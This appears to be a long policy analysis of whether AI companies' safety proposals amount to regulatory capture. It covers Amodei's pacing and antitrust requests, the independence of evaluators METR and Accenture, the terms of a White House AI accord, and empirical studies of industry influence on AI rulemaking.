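American antitrust law, chiefly the Sherman Act, restricts agreements between competitors, so a joint slowdown raises a problem even if everyone means well. Suppose two leading developers each take in 100 a year and spend 60 on training. Neither can cut spending alone, because its customers would move to the better model. If both agree to spend 40, each keeps its revenue and its profit rises from 40 to 60, while customers pay the same for weaker models. The public may still gain if the extra time prevents a disaster, but the companies profit either way.

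A third developer outside the agreement could keep spending and take the other two developers' customers. It could also defeat the purpose of slowing down by moving fast. So the two would want the government to bind it whether they were protecting their profits as a cartel or sincerely believed in safety. Amodei's preference for regulation that covers even unwilling companies is therefore no evidence of either motive.

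Good intentions are also a weak legal defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination on pace are "legally challenging". In a passage quoted in Townhall, he wrote that it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled the companies' discussions. Officials could take part in such talks without a change in the law, although press accounts call his proposal a request for an antitrust waiver. An antitrust exemption would need an act of Congress and would let companies agree on limits that are now unlawful. OpenAI's lobbying reports list a narrower antitrust protection, for sharing information rather than agreeing on pace.

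Some critics want strict regulation and no exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse" and proposes a way to organize safety talks without one. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) argues that Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition leads to bad outcomes. It grants that his concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down.

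The case against an antitrust exemption is strong. Developers can already warn each other about dangerous behavior and compare testing methods at little legal risk. An exemption would mainly let them agree on how fast to develop AI, a decision that affects everyone and that elected officials should make. The best counterargument is that Congress may take years to act. If the government set the limits itself, it would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that follow a legal limit are not colluding.

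### The accusation of capture

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, answered Amodei within a week. He told the companies to stop pretending that METR was independent and that "antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He wrote that if they insisted on their own regulatory framework, it would prove to be another bid for regulatory capture.

Erickson developed the argument in Townhall, writing that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can absorb easily and a startup cannot. Liability for harm, by contrast, grows with how much a company sells, and he says the essay never mentions product liability. He argues that if Congress required federal approval for models above a certain size, Anthropic would qualify and startups would not. In his account, the approving agency's advisers would come from nonprofits that Anthropic's investors fund, and METR would inspect Anthropic's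 competitors. He expects Meta to lose most, because its open models threaten to undercut companies that sell access to closed ones.

The entry-cost example supports the first part of this. If the law requires audits that cost each company 20, a rival that expects to earn 15 stays out, and the incumbent earns 80 instead of 70. Such a law is even more valuable to Anthropic because it has promised to admit evaluators. An incumbent that pays 20 for audits voluntarily still faces the rival and earns only 50, so requiring audits of everyone raises its profit by 30 instead of 10.

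By the same numbers, the promise was a poor bet for a company interested only in profit. Without a promise or a law, the incumbent earns 70. After making the promise, it earns 80 if a law follows and 50 if none does, so the promise raises expected profit only if it increases the chance of a law from zero to more than two-thirds. When Amodei made the promise, the White House was already fighting state AI laws. The example leaves out other rewards, such as the trust of customers and investors. Investors mattered because Anthropic was preparing to go public.

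If liability instead took a fifth of every company's earnings, the small rival would keep 12 of its 15 and still enter, while the incumbent's earnings would fall from 70 to 56. A company that wanted to shut out competitors would therefore prefer audits, as Erickson implies. A company could also prefer audits for an honest reason, since liability applies only after the harm and no developer could pay for a catastrophe whose damage exceeded its assets.

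The effect of a pace limit on open-model developers depends on whom it covers. Erickson says that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If both groups would otherwise progress at the same speed and a law halves the speed of the leading companies only, the open developers would catch up after eight months. If the law halves everyone's speed, they would stay behind, and the gap would take eight months to cover instead of four. A strict duty to monitor models after release could also make open release impossible, and no exemption for size would solve this. A company can monitor or withdraw a closed model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can do this with a model that people have already downloaded.

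Erickson's claims about people are weaker than his economic arguments. He writes that Coxon received a scholarship in 2022 from a foundation belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, an Anthropic investor. The first three accounts to spread Coxon's post ran groups funded through an organization that directs the giving of another investor, Jaan Tallinn. Both men are major donors to AI safety, so many people in the field have similar connections to them, and these connections do not show that anyone arranged the resignation. Coxon's complaint was also about the whole industry, including the company he was leaving. Erickson says that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but Anthropic's 2021 announcement named Tallinn as the leader and Moskovitz as a participant. Erickson admits that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the column.

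### How independent METR is

Sacks described METR as "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative claims that METR gets part of its funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has since joined Anthropic. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and Dario's sister.

METR says that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. That could be true even if METR received the foundation grant that The American Conservative describes, because a foundation grant is not a payment from a company. METR's statement therefore answers the charge that Anthropic pays it, but not the charge that people with a stake in Anthropic do. The foundation's influence would also depend on the size of the grant, which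 The American Conservative does not give. A foundation that provided half of METR's budget would have far more power over it than one that provided 2%.

The terms of METR's work are better evidence than its connections. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had offices, company computers and access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Clubic adds that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This restriction protects secrets, but it also confirms that METR has other dealings with the company it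 evaluates.

Anthropic did not offer these terms from the start. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. It also reported that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

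Critics have focused less on Accenture, although its position is harder to defend. Anthropic funds the consulting firm's evaluation work directly, and says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. An AFP report in The Straits Times says each company expects to invest at least that much, which need not be a fee to Accenture.

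On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on evaluators' independence. They wrote that an evaluator should not belong to a frontier developer, have other significant business with one or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture helps companies deploy AI and was already a partner of several model developers, so it may fail the second condition. METR seems to meet all three if its statement about funding is accurate.

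For now, AI developers choose their own evaluators. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organizations control oversight. A public body that assigned evaluators and paid them from a common fund would address much of the criticism of METR and Accenture.

### Concern or commercial advantage

Nobody can observe Amodei's motives, and the two explanations overlap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a second essay published in November, Amodei (2026) explains that Anthropic tries to start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to win over recruits and customers. He adds that this works better for the leading company. Someone who sincerely believes this has a safety reason to want commercial success, so evidence that a proposal would help Anthropic cannot settle whether Amodei is sincere.

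The details of what a company asks for are more informative. A company mainly worried about safety has little reason to object if a law exempts small developers that pose little danger, funds audits with public money, lets someone other than the company choose the auditor, or adds liability for harm, while a company that wants a barrier to competitors would resist most of these provisions. It is also revealing how the company acts when no rival follows, particularly whether it delays its own models even when that hurts its business, and whether its lobbyists ask for the same things as its chief executive.

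Anthropic's record on these tests is mixed. It supports public or pooled funding and gave METR rights that could embarrass the company, but it also tried to keep more control over publication. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. Outsiders would need details of those decisions to check his claim.

Amodei's proposal could be a serious barrier to small companies or hardly one at all, depending on how expensive an audit Congress required. Anthropic's planned spending with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year. A developer just above California's $500 million revenue threshold would have to spend 40% of its revenue to match that. Desks for six METR employees cost very little by comparison.

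Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome. By December 2026, no legislature had required embedded evaluators or limited the pace of development, so Sacks and Erickson are warning about capture that might happen.

### A federal agency or a ban

Others in Congress wanted the government to take control itself. Within days of Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency to police AI, according to Townhall. An agency could write binding rules for companies that would never adopt them voluntarily, but it would need experts, many of whom have worked for the companies or for nonprofits with the same donors. Campaigners who support Sanders's data center moratorium have gone further by calling for a ban on superintelligence, the technology industry's usual term for AI that surpasses human abilities.

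Amodei opposes stopping development because he thinks that authoritarian states would build the technology first and that companies can build it safely. Supporters of a ban can reply that he said in September progress might outrun the industry's ability to control its systems. The disagreement is partly about whether safety research can catch up in a year or two, and nobody has shown that it can.

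Any ban would also need to define "super intelligence" carefully. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that this stretches the term to cover today's systems. A ban that used the term in Trump's sense would therefore apply to existing software as simple as a spelling checker.

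### What the accord contains

Trump, Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed the accord. Nadella, the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and executives from AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Each company commits to "four layers of controls and audits", which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes almost in full:

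- internal controls that monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord is much weaker than the September proposals.

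| Subject | Amodei's September essay | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check | Evaluators with continuing, employee-like access, including to training | An auditor or evaluator whose access the text does not specify |
| Reporting of problems | Evaluators report incidents | Auditors report to a committee of the company's own board |
| Pace of development | Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | No limit |
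| Meetings between companies | Coordination on standards and pace, with government support | Regular meetings on standards and best practices |
| Legal force | Governments should require evaluators at every frontier developer | None, though it "may make sense" to write the steps into law later |

The accord gives the companies a reason to meet but no antitrust exemption, which a president cannot grant by signing a document with them. The companies would still risk a lawsuit if they discussed the pace of development at these meetings. The accord also does not address job displacement, although Amodei's essay listed serious economic disruption among the risks of AI.

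National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the document sets no penalties, names no supervising agency and does not specify what auditors must test. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, when asked why the rules were not tougher, answered that the chief executives "love" America.

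The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more favorable to the accord. The institute, which generally opposes government regulation, approves of letting companies choose auditors without government licenses. It also argues that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that broke its public promise, though a promise of "robust" controls is vague enough that a breach would be hard to prove. Cato criticizes the accord for leaving unclear when the government may intervene.

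The accord is closer to what Huang wanted than to what Amodei and Altman had asked for. It makes "every company" responsible for developing its own technology safely, which resembles Huang's argument from two weeks earlier. Trump already opposed new rules, so the resemblance does not show that Nvidia influenced the wording. The companies that wanted mandatory rules did not get them, so the term entry-restricting capture describes the accord poorly. The accord could still contribute to corrosive capture if companies or officials use it as a reason to reject binding laws.

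### The accord since September

On October 4 Trump named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, separate from the Justice Department's similarly named task force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Trump had also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not name its members or explain its powers.

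In his November essay, Amodei treats the accord as a first step and asks Congress for binding rules. He lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and general pacing of the frontier. Putting the speed limits in law would reduce the need for an antitrust exemption and weaken Sacks's cartel accusation. The accusation that audits burden small companies would remain, since it depends on which developers the law covers.

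The administration's AI task force met the six companies again on December 3, with SpaceX attending for Musk's AI business. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the White House's account of what they agreed:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor; announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
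| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls; aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The deadlines make the accord easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has named an auditor on time. The standards due in January will be "internal", so an auditor may be checking a company against rules the company wrote itself, as in Illinois. The White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

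## Studies of industry influence on AI policy

Sacks and Erickson accused AI companies of regulatory capture on the basis of a single proposal. Researchers have looked for industry influence across many decisions, using interviews, news articles and public comments to federal agencies. Their work shows fairly well how companies try to influence AI policy, but much less about how often they succeed, because hardly any of it compares a company's requests with later changes in policy texts.

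### What experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Interviewees looked at a table of ways companies might influence policy, an early version of the published list of 15, and picked the ones they thought mattered most for AI.

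| Mechanism | Interviews that raised it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would let China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university research centers |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous executives |
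| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money for sympathetic candidates |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delaying the work of a standards body |
| Private threats | 0 | Warning an official of a lawsuit |

These numbers count the interviews that raised each mechanism, not the laws it changed. Experts outside the companies can see public arguments much more easily than private threats, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence that threats don't happen. The ranking is also out of date. Only four interviewees considered donations important at the time, though another expected them to become important, and the super PAC network Leading the Future launched 18 months later.

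Most interviewees feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted it was happening. One said that developers had not yet managed to commercialize their products, so they had no market to protect. The other thought that regulatory barriers meant little when a training run cost a billion dollars. The first reason has weakened now that Anthropic is preparing to go public, but the second still counts against Erickson's prediction for companies that train the largest models.

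Most of the experts also did not believe that American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. They could hardly have agreed on a test for capture, since they named 14 goals for regulation, including innovation, competition, legal certainty and community empowerment. Experts may therefore disagree about whether a rule that sacrifices one of these goals for another is a sign of capture or a sensible compromise.

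The interviews are most useful on agenda-setting, because some of what the experts described can be compared with later events. The experts worried that voluntary company policies, such as the safety framework Anthropic published in 2023, would become the model for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to adopt their existing practices, which would cost them little and force competitors to match them. California's SB 53 adopted the developers' own frameworks a year and a half later, but it exempted small competitors, so the staffer's explanation only partly fits the law.

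### Safety technology as a legal argument

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that tools AI companies develop and present as answers to concerns about privacy, fairness and safety have an "ulterior function" as means of legal influence. These tools include encryption, synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) and federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on users' own devices. According to Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Yew and Judge show that technical claims about safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favor AI companies.

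A company might train a medical model on synthetic patient records and argue that privacy law no longer applies because the patients do not exist. The argument is correct as long as nobody can trace the records back to real people. A regulator without the staff to test this may accept the claim, and the company would then avoid the rule without asking anyone to change it.

This kind of argument explains how influence could work but does not show how common it is. A single tool can both protect patients and reduce a company's legal duties, so the company's interest in it is no reason to reject it. Regulators need evidence that the tool works, preferably from someone other than its developer.

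### Counting capture in news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, tried to catalogue every method of influence and count how often each appeared in the news. Their list has 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political contributions;
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who own shares in a company they regulate;
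- market influence, such as setting standards through an industry consortium;
- elusion of law, such as ignoring or misinterpreting existing rules;
- influence on knowledge and public debate, such as funding research or exaggerating what a product can do.

The researchers built the list from earlier studies, campaign groups' reports and the news, then applied it to 100 articles. They drew 25 of these at random from a pool of 100 that seven experts had gathered from their own reading over ten months of weekly meetings. The other 75 came from a Google News search covering periods around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, between October 2023 and March 2025. The search returned 24,629 results. The team kept only Reuters articles, because an earlier analysis had rated Reuters the most reliable source, and then only those with relevant words in the title,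 such as "OpenAI", "Musk", "antitrust" or "policy". This left 683 articles. The researchers read the titles and kept 181, from which they sampled 75 across the three periods.

Two members of the team read each article separately and marked every mechanism they found. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed the differences, dropped labels they could not agree on, and ended with 249 instances. Discussion corrects oversights, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team using the same list might produce a noticeably different count.

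How the team selected articles matters even more. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the experts had collected (about 10 of 25) and 3% of the Reuters articles (about 2 of 75). The gap arose because the experts had looked for articles about capture, while Reuters reporters were covering summits and legislation. That 64 of the 75 Reuters articles contained at least one mechanism therefore does not mean that companies had captured 85% of AI policy.

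Birhane and colleagues acknowledge this limit, calling their study descriptive and interpretive and writing that it does not seek to quantify how far capture occurs or what causes it. They nevertheless urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. That advice may be right, but it has to rest on the other research they cite, because many of the 249 instances would not meet Wei and colleagues' definition of capture, which requires a harmful policy outcome. A company that breaks a privacy law, for instance, has not changed the law, though Birhane and her co-authors reasonably fear that repeated violations will make weak enforcement normal.

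Birhane and colleagues' web page about the paper and the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* both suggest that all 100 articles in the sample appeared around the selected events, but the paper describes only the 75 Reuters articles that way.

The study is more convincing on the arguments that accompany lobbying. Of the 100 articles, 16 included the claim that regulation stifles innovation and 15 included complaints about red tape. Wei's interviewees had also put agenda-setting first, so both methods suggest that companies and their allies rely heavily on shaping how officials see the problem. Neither method can show that this changed officials' minds.

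### What commenters tell federal agencies

American agencies normally publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from anyone and must consider them before issuing the final version. The comments give researchers a large public record to study. One theory of capture, which the law professor Wendy Wagner calls information capture, holds that companies gain control over decisions by submitting more technical material than anyone else can.

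Tran and colleagues at the University of Washington tested part of this theory on AI. They searched for federal dockets, the public files on proposed rules or requests for information, and kept 40 that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets came from ten agencies and contained 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed near-identical letters and comments shorter than two pages. AI models then extracted the sources each comment cited. The models found and labeled citations correctly about four times out of five when checked against 4,813 passages the team had marked by hand.

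The main results compare comments of the same length. The first column below is calculated from the study's estimate that a business comment of typical length contains about four citations. The other two columns give each group's rate relative to businesses.

| Commenter | Citations in a typical comment | Research articles cited | Legal sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times | 0.5 times |
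| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | No clear difference | 3.3 times |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times | No clear difference |
| Civil society organizations | 9.3 | 3.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Universities | 9.6 | About 8 times | No clear difference |

Businesses cited less evidence than any other kind of organization. Tran and colleagues conclude that their data give little support to the idea that companies can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone. They add that the result fits poorly with the industry's own calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

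The word "alone" is important because companies can also influence officials through lobbying, congressional testimony and the press. Counting citations also misses information that a company can provide without citing anything, such as its own test results or the cost of a proposed requirement, and nobody else may have that information. Comparing comments of equal length leaves out the part of Wagner's theory that concerns the total volume of material. If companies submit longer comments than others, they may still supply more evidence overall. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited much more law than the companies did, so the industry may leave legal citations to them.

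The researchers also found that about 56% of the commenters in this part of the analysis cited themselves at least once. Thirty-eight organizations, including 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities, produced 55% of these self-citations. Self-citations made up 40% of the research cited by universities and 16% of that cited by businesses, which contradicts the statement in the paper's discussion section that businesses most often refer to their own research. But businesses more often cited their own work before it was peer reviewed (64% of their self-citations, compared with 38.5% for universities).

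The filters removed comments from many people who fear for their jobs. Individuals wrote 8,327 of the 10,452 comments that were too short. The paper's example of near-identical letters comes from an artist and a small business owner, who both wrote that AI companies' demands for exemptions from copyright law threatened their work. Removing such letters makes sense in a study of cited evidence. Agencies may also set them aside, since earlier research found that mass campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules.

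### Whether comments change the rules

Researchers have studied for decades, in areas other than AI, whether agencies listen to some commenters more than others. Early studies found little evidence that business had special influence. Jason and Susan Yackee then found in 2006 that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. Alexander Love's 2026 analysis of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of the comments agencies cited had led to no change in the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they did so to protect themselves in court. An agency may therefore cite a company's comment in the explanation of a final rule even though the comment had no effect on the rule.

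*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) uses the most detailed method for measuring changes in a rule. It covers 36 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings and 70,075 comments on them. Fan and Yao divided each rule into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, instead of asking whether the whole rule changed. AI models identified the obligations in the proposed and final versions and matched comments to them. The two researchers then checked samples without seeing the models' answers.

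Among 12,243 proposed obligations, the agency revised 69% of those that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others. This gap may not reflect commenters' influence, because it shrank and could no longer be distinguished from chance when Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking. It probably shrank because disputed rules attract more comments and are also rewritten more. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference to whether it changed. Most revisions were to obligations that nobody had commented on.

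Fan and Yao's comparison of organizations with individuals is less reliable because they had to infer who wrote each comment from its title. Their software also often confused changes of wording with changes of substance, so they corrected its labels by hand for the obligations that mattered most.

For AI policy, the most useful figure is 51.5%. Agencies revise about half of their draft obligations even without much public attention, so a clause that a company complains about can easily change for reasons unrelated to the complaint. The EPA results may not otherwise carry over to AI rules, because few of the AI rules that companies have fought over came from this procedure. Legislatures wrote the state laws, and appointed experts drafted the European code.

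### The AI Action Plan and the problem of agreement

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan, a list of federal priorities, should contain. NITRD, a federal program that coordinates computing research, posted 10,068 responses. IAPP counted about 755 from companies, nonprofits, academics and other organizations, and most of the rest came from individuals. Who responds depends heavily on how a government asks. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares consultations on AI in three countries, found that in Australia individuals sent 36% of the responses and firms sent 24%.

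*The People Have Spoken*, by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, used close reading and software to compare the positions of large technology companies, investors, universities and civil society in the American responses. IAPP compared the organizations' requests with the actions in the final plan. GZERO Media (2025) had predicted in March that the plan would show whether Silicon Valley "really has pull" with the administration.

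A match between a request and a final text cannot by itself show industry influence. Officials may already have held the same view. Washington Technology's *Inside industry’s wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) noted that common themes in the submissions fitted the administration's optimistic, pro-industry position. Companies may have chosen those themes because they knew they would be welcome, in which case the administration influenced the requests.

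Several groups may also have asked for the same policy. According to Just Security, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the think tank CNAS and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, all wanted energy and infrastructure reforms. The president then signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centers. The similarity between the requests and the order doesn't show which of the five requests mattered, or whether any did.

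A mismatch between a company's request and the final text can be equally misleading. A company that expects to compromise may ask to delete a whole section when it would be content with a longer deadline. If it gets the longer deadline, the result would look like a failure in a simple comparison. A company may also have kept something worse for it out of the published text.

### How to detect influence

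Researchers can get much closer to an answer when officials publish a draft, receive dated requests and then publish a revised version. The method would build on Fan and Yao's:

1. Divide the first draft into separate provisions.
2. Record who asked to change each provision, in which direction and on what date.
3. Have other people, who have not seen the requests, judge whether each provision became stricter or weaker in the next draft.
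4. Compare the provisions a company wanted weakened with those it left alone, within the same document.
5. Set aside changes that officials had announced before the request arrived.

Suppose a company writes to officials asking them to weaken 20 of the 40 provisions in a draft safety code. The officials had already announced that they would reconsider eight of those 20.

| Provisions | Number | Weaker in the next draft | Share |
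|---|---|---|---|
| All that the company wanted weakened | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Reconsideration already announced | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| No earlier announcement | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| Company did not mention them | 20 | 9 | 45% |

The company got 12 of its 20 requests, but it may have had no effect. The provisions it ignored also became weaker 45% of the time, and its success rate excluding the announced changes is slightly lower than that. Influence would be much more plausible if the share in the third row were 90%, and the evidence would be stronger still if the new draft repeated unusual wording from the company's letter.

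Even then, companies choose which provisions to contest. The comparison will exaggerate their influence if they concentrate on clauses they expect to win, and understate it if they concentrate on the clauses officials care about most. The data must also include other groups' requests, because a civil society organization may have asked for the same change. The method cannot detect influence on the first draft, which is a serious gap because agenda-setting was the mechanism Wei's interviewees named most often, and one thought the stage before a proposal exists might be the most important.

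Governments rarely publish everything such a study needs. California's working group on frontier AI came close when it published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and explained how it had revised the text, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). But in line with the privacy terms on its feedback form, the group did not name who had made each point, so researchers can match a response to a change only if the respondent published it. Outsiders cannot see JTC 21's working papers at all.

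The European code of practice offers better material, because its drafts are dated and investigators obtained written requests from Google and Microsoft. A researcher could use these to check whether provisions the two companies opposed were weakened more often than others, and whether the changes came after the requests. Researchers still lack the minutes of the companies' private workshops with the chairs.
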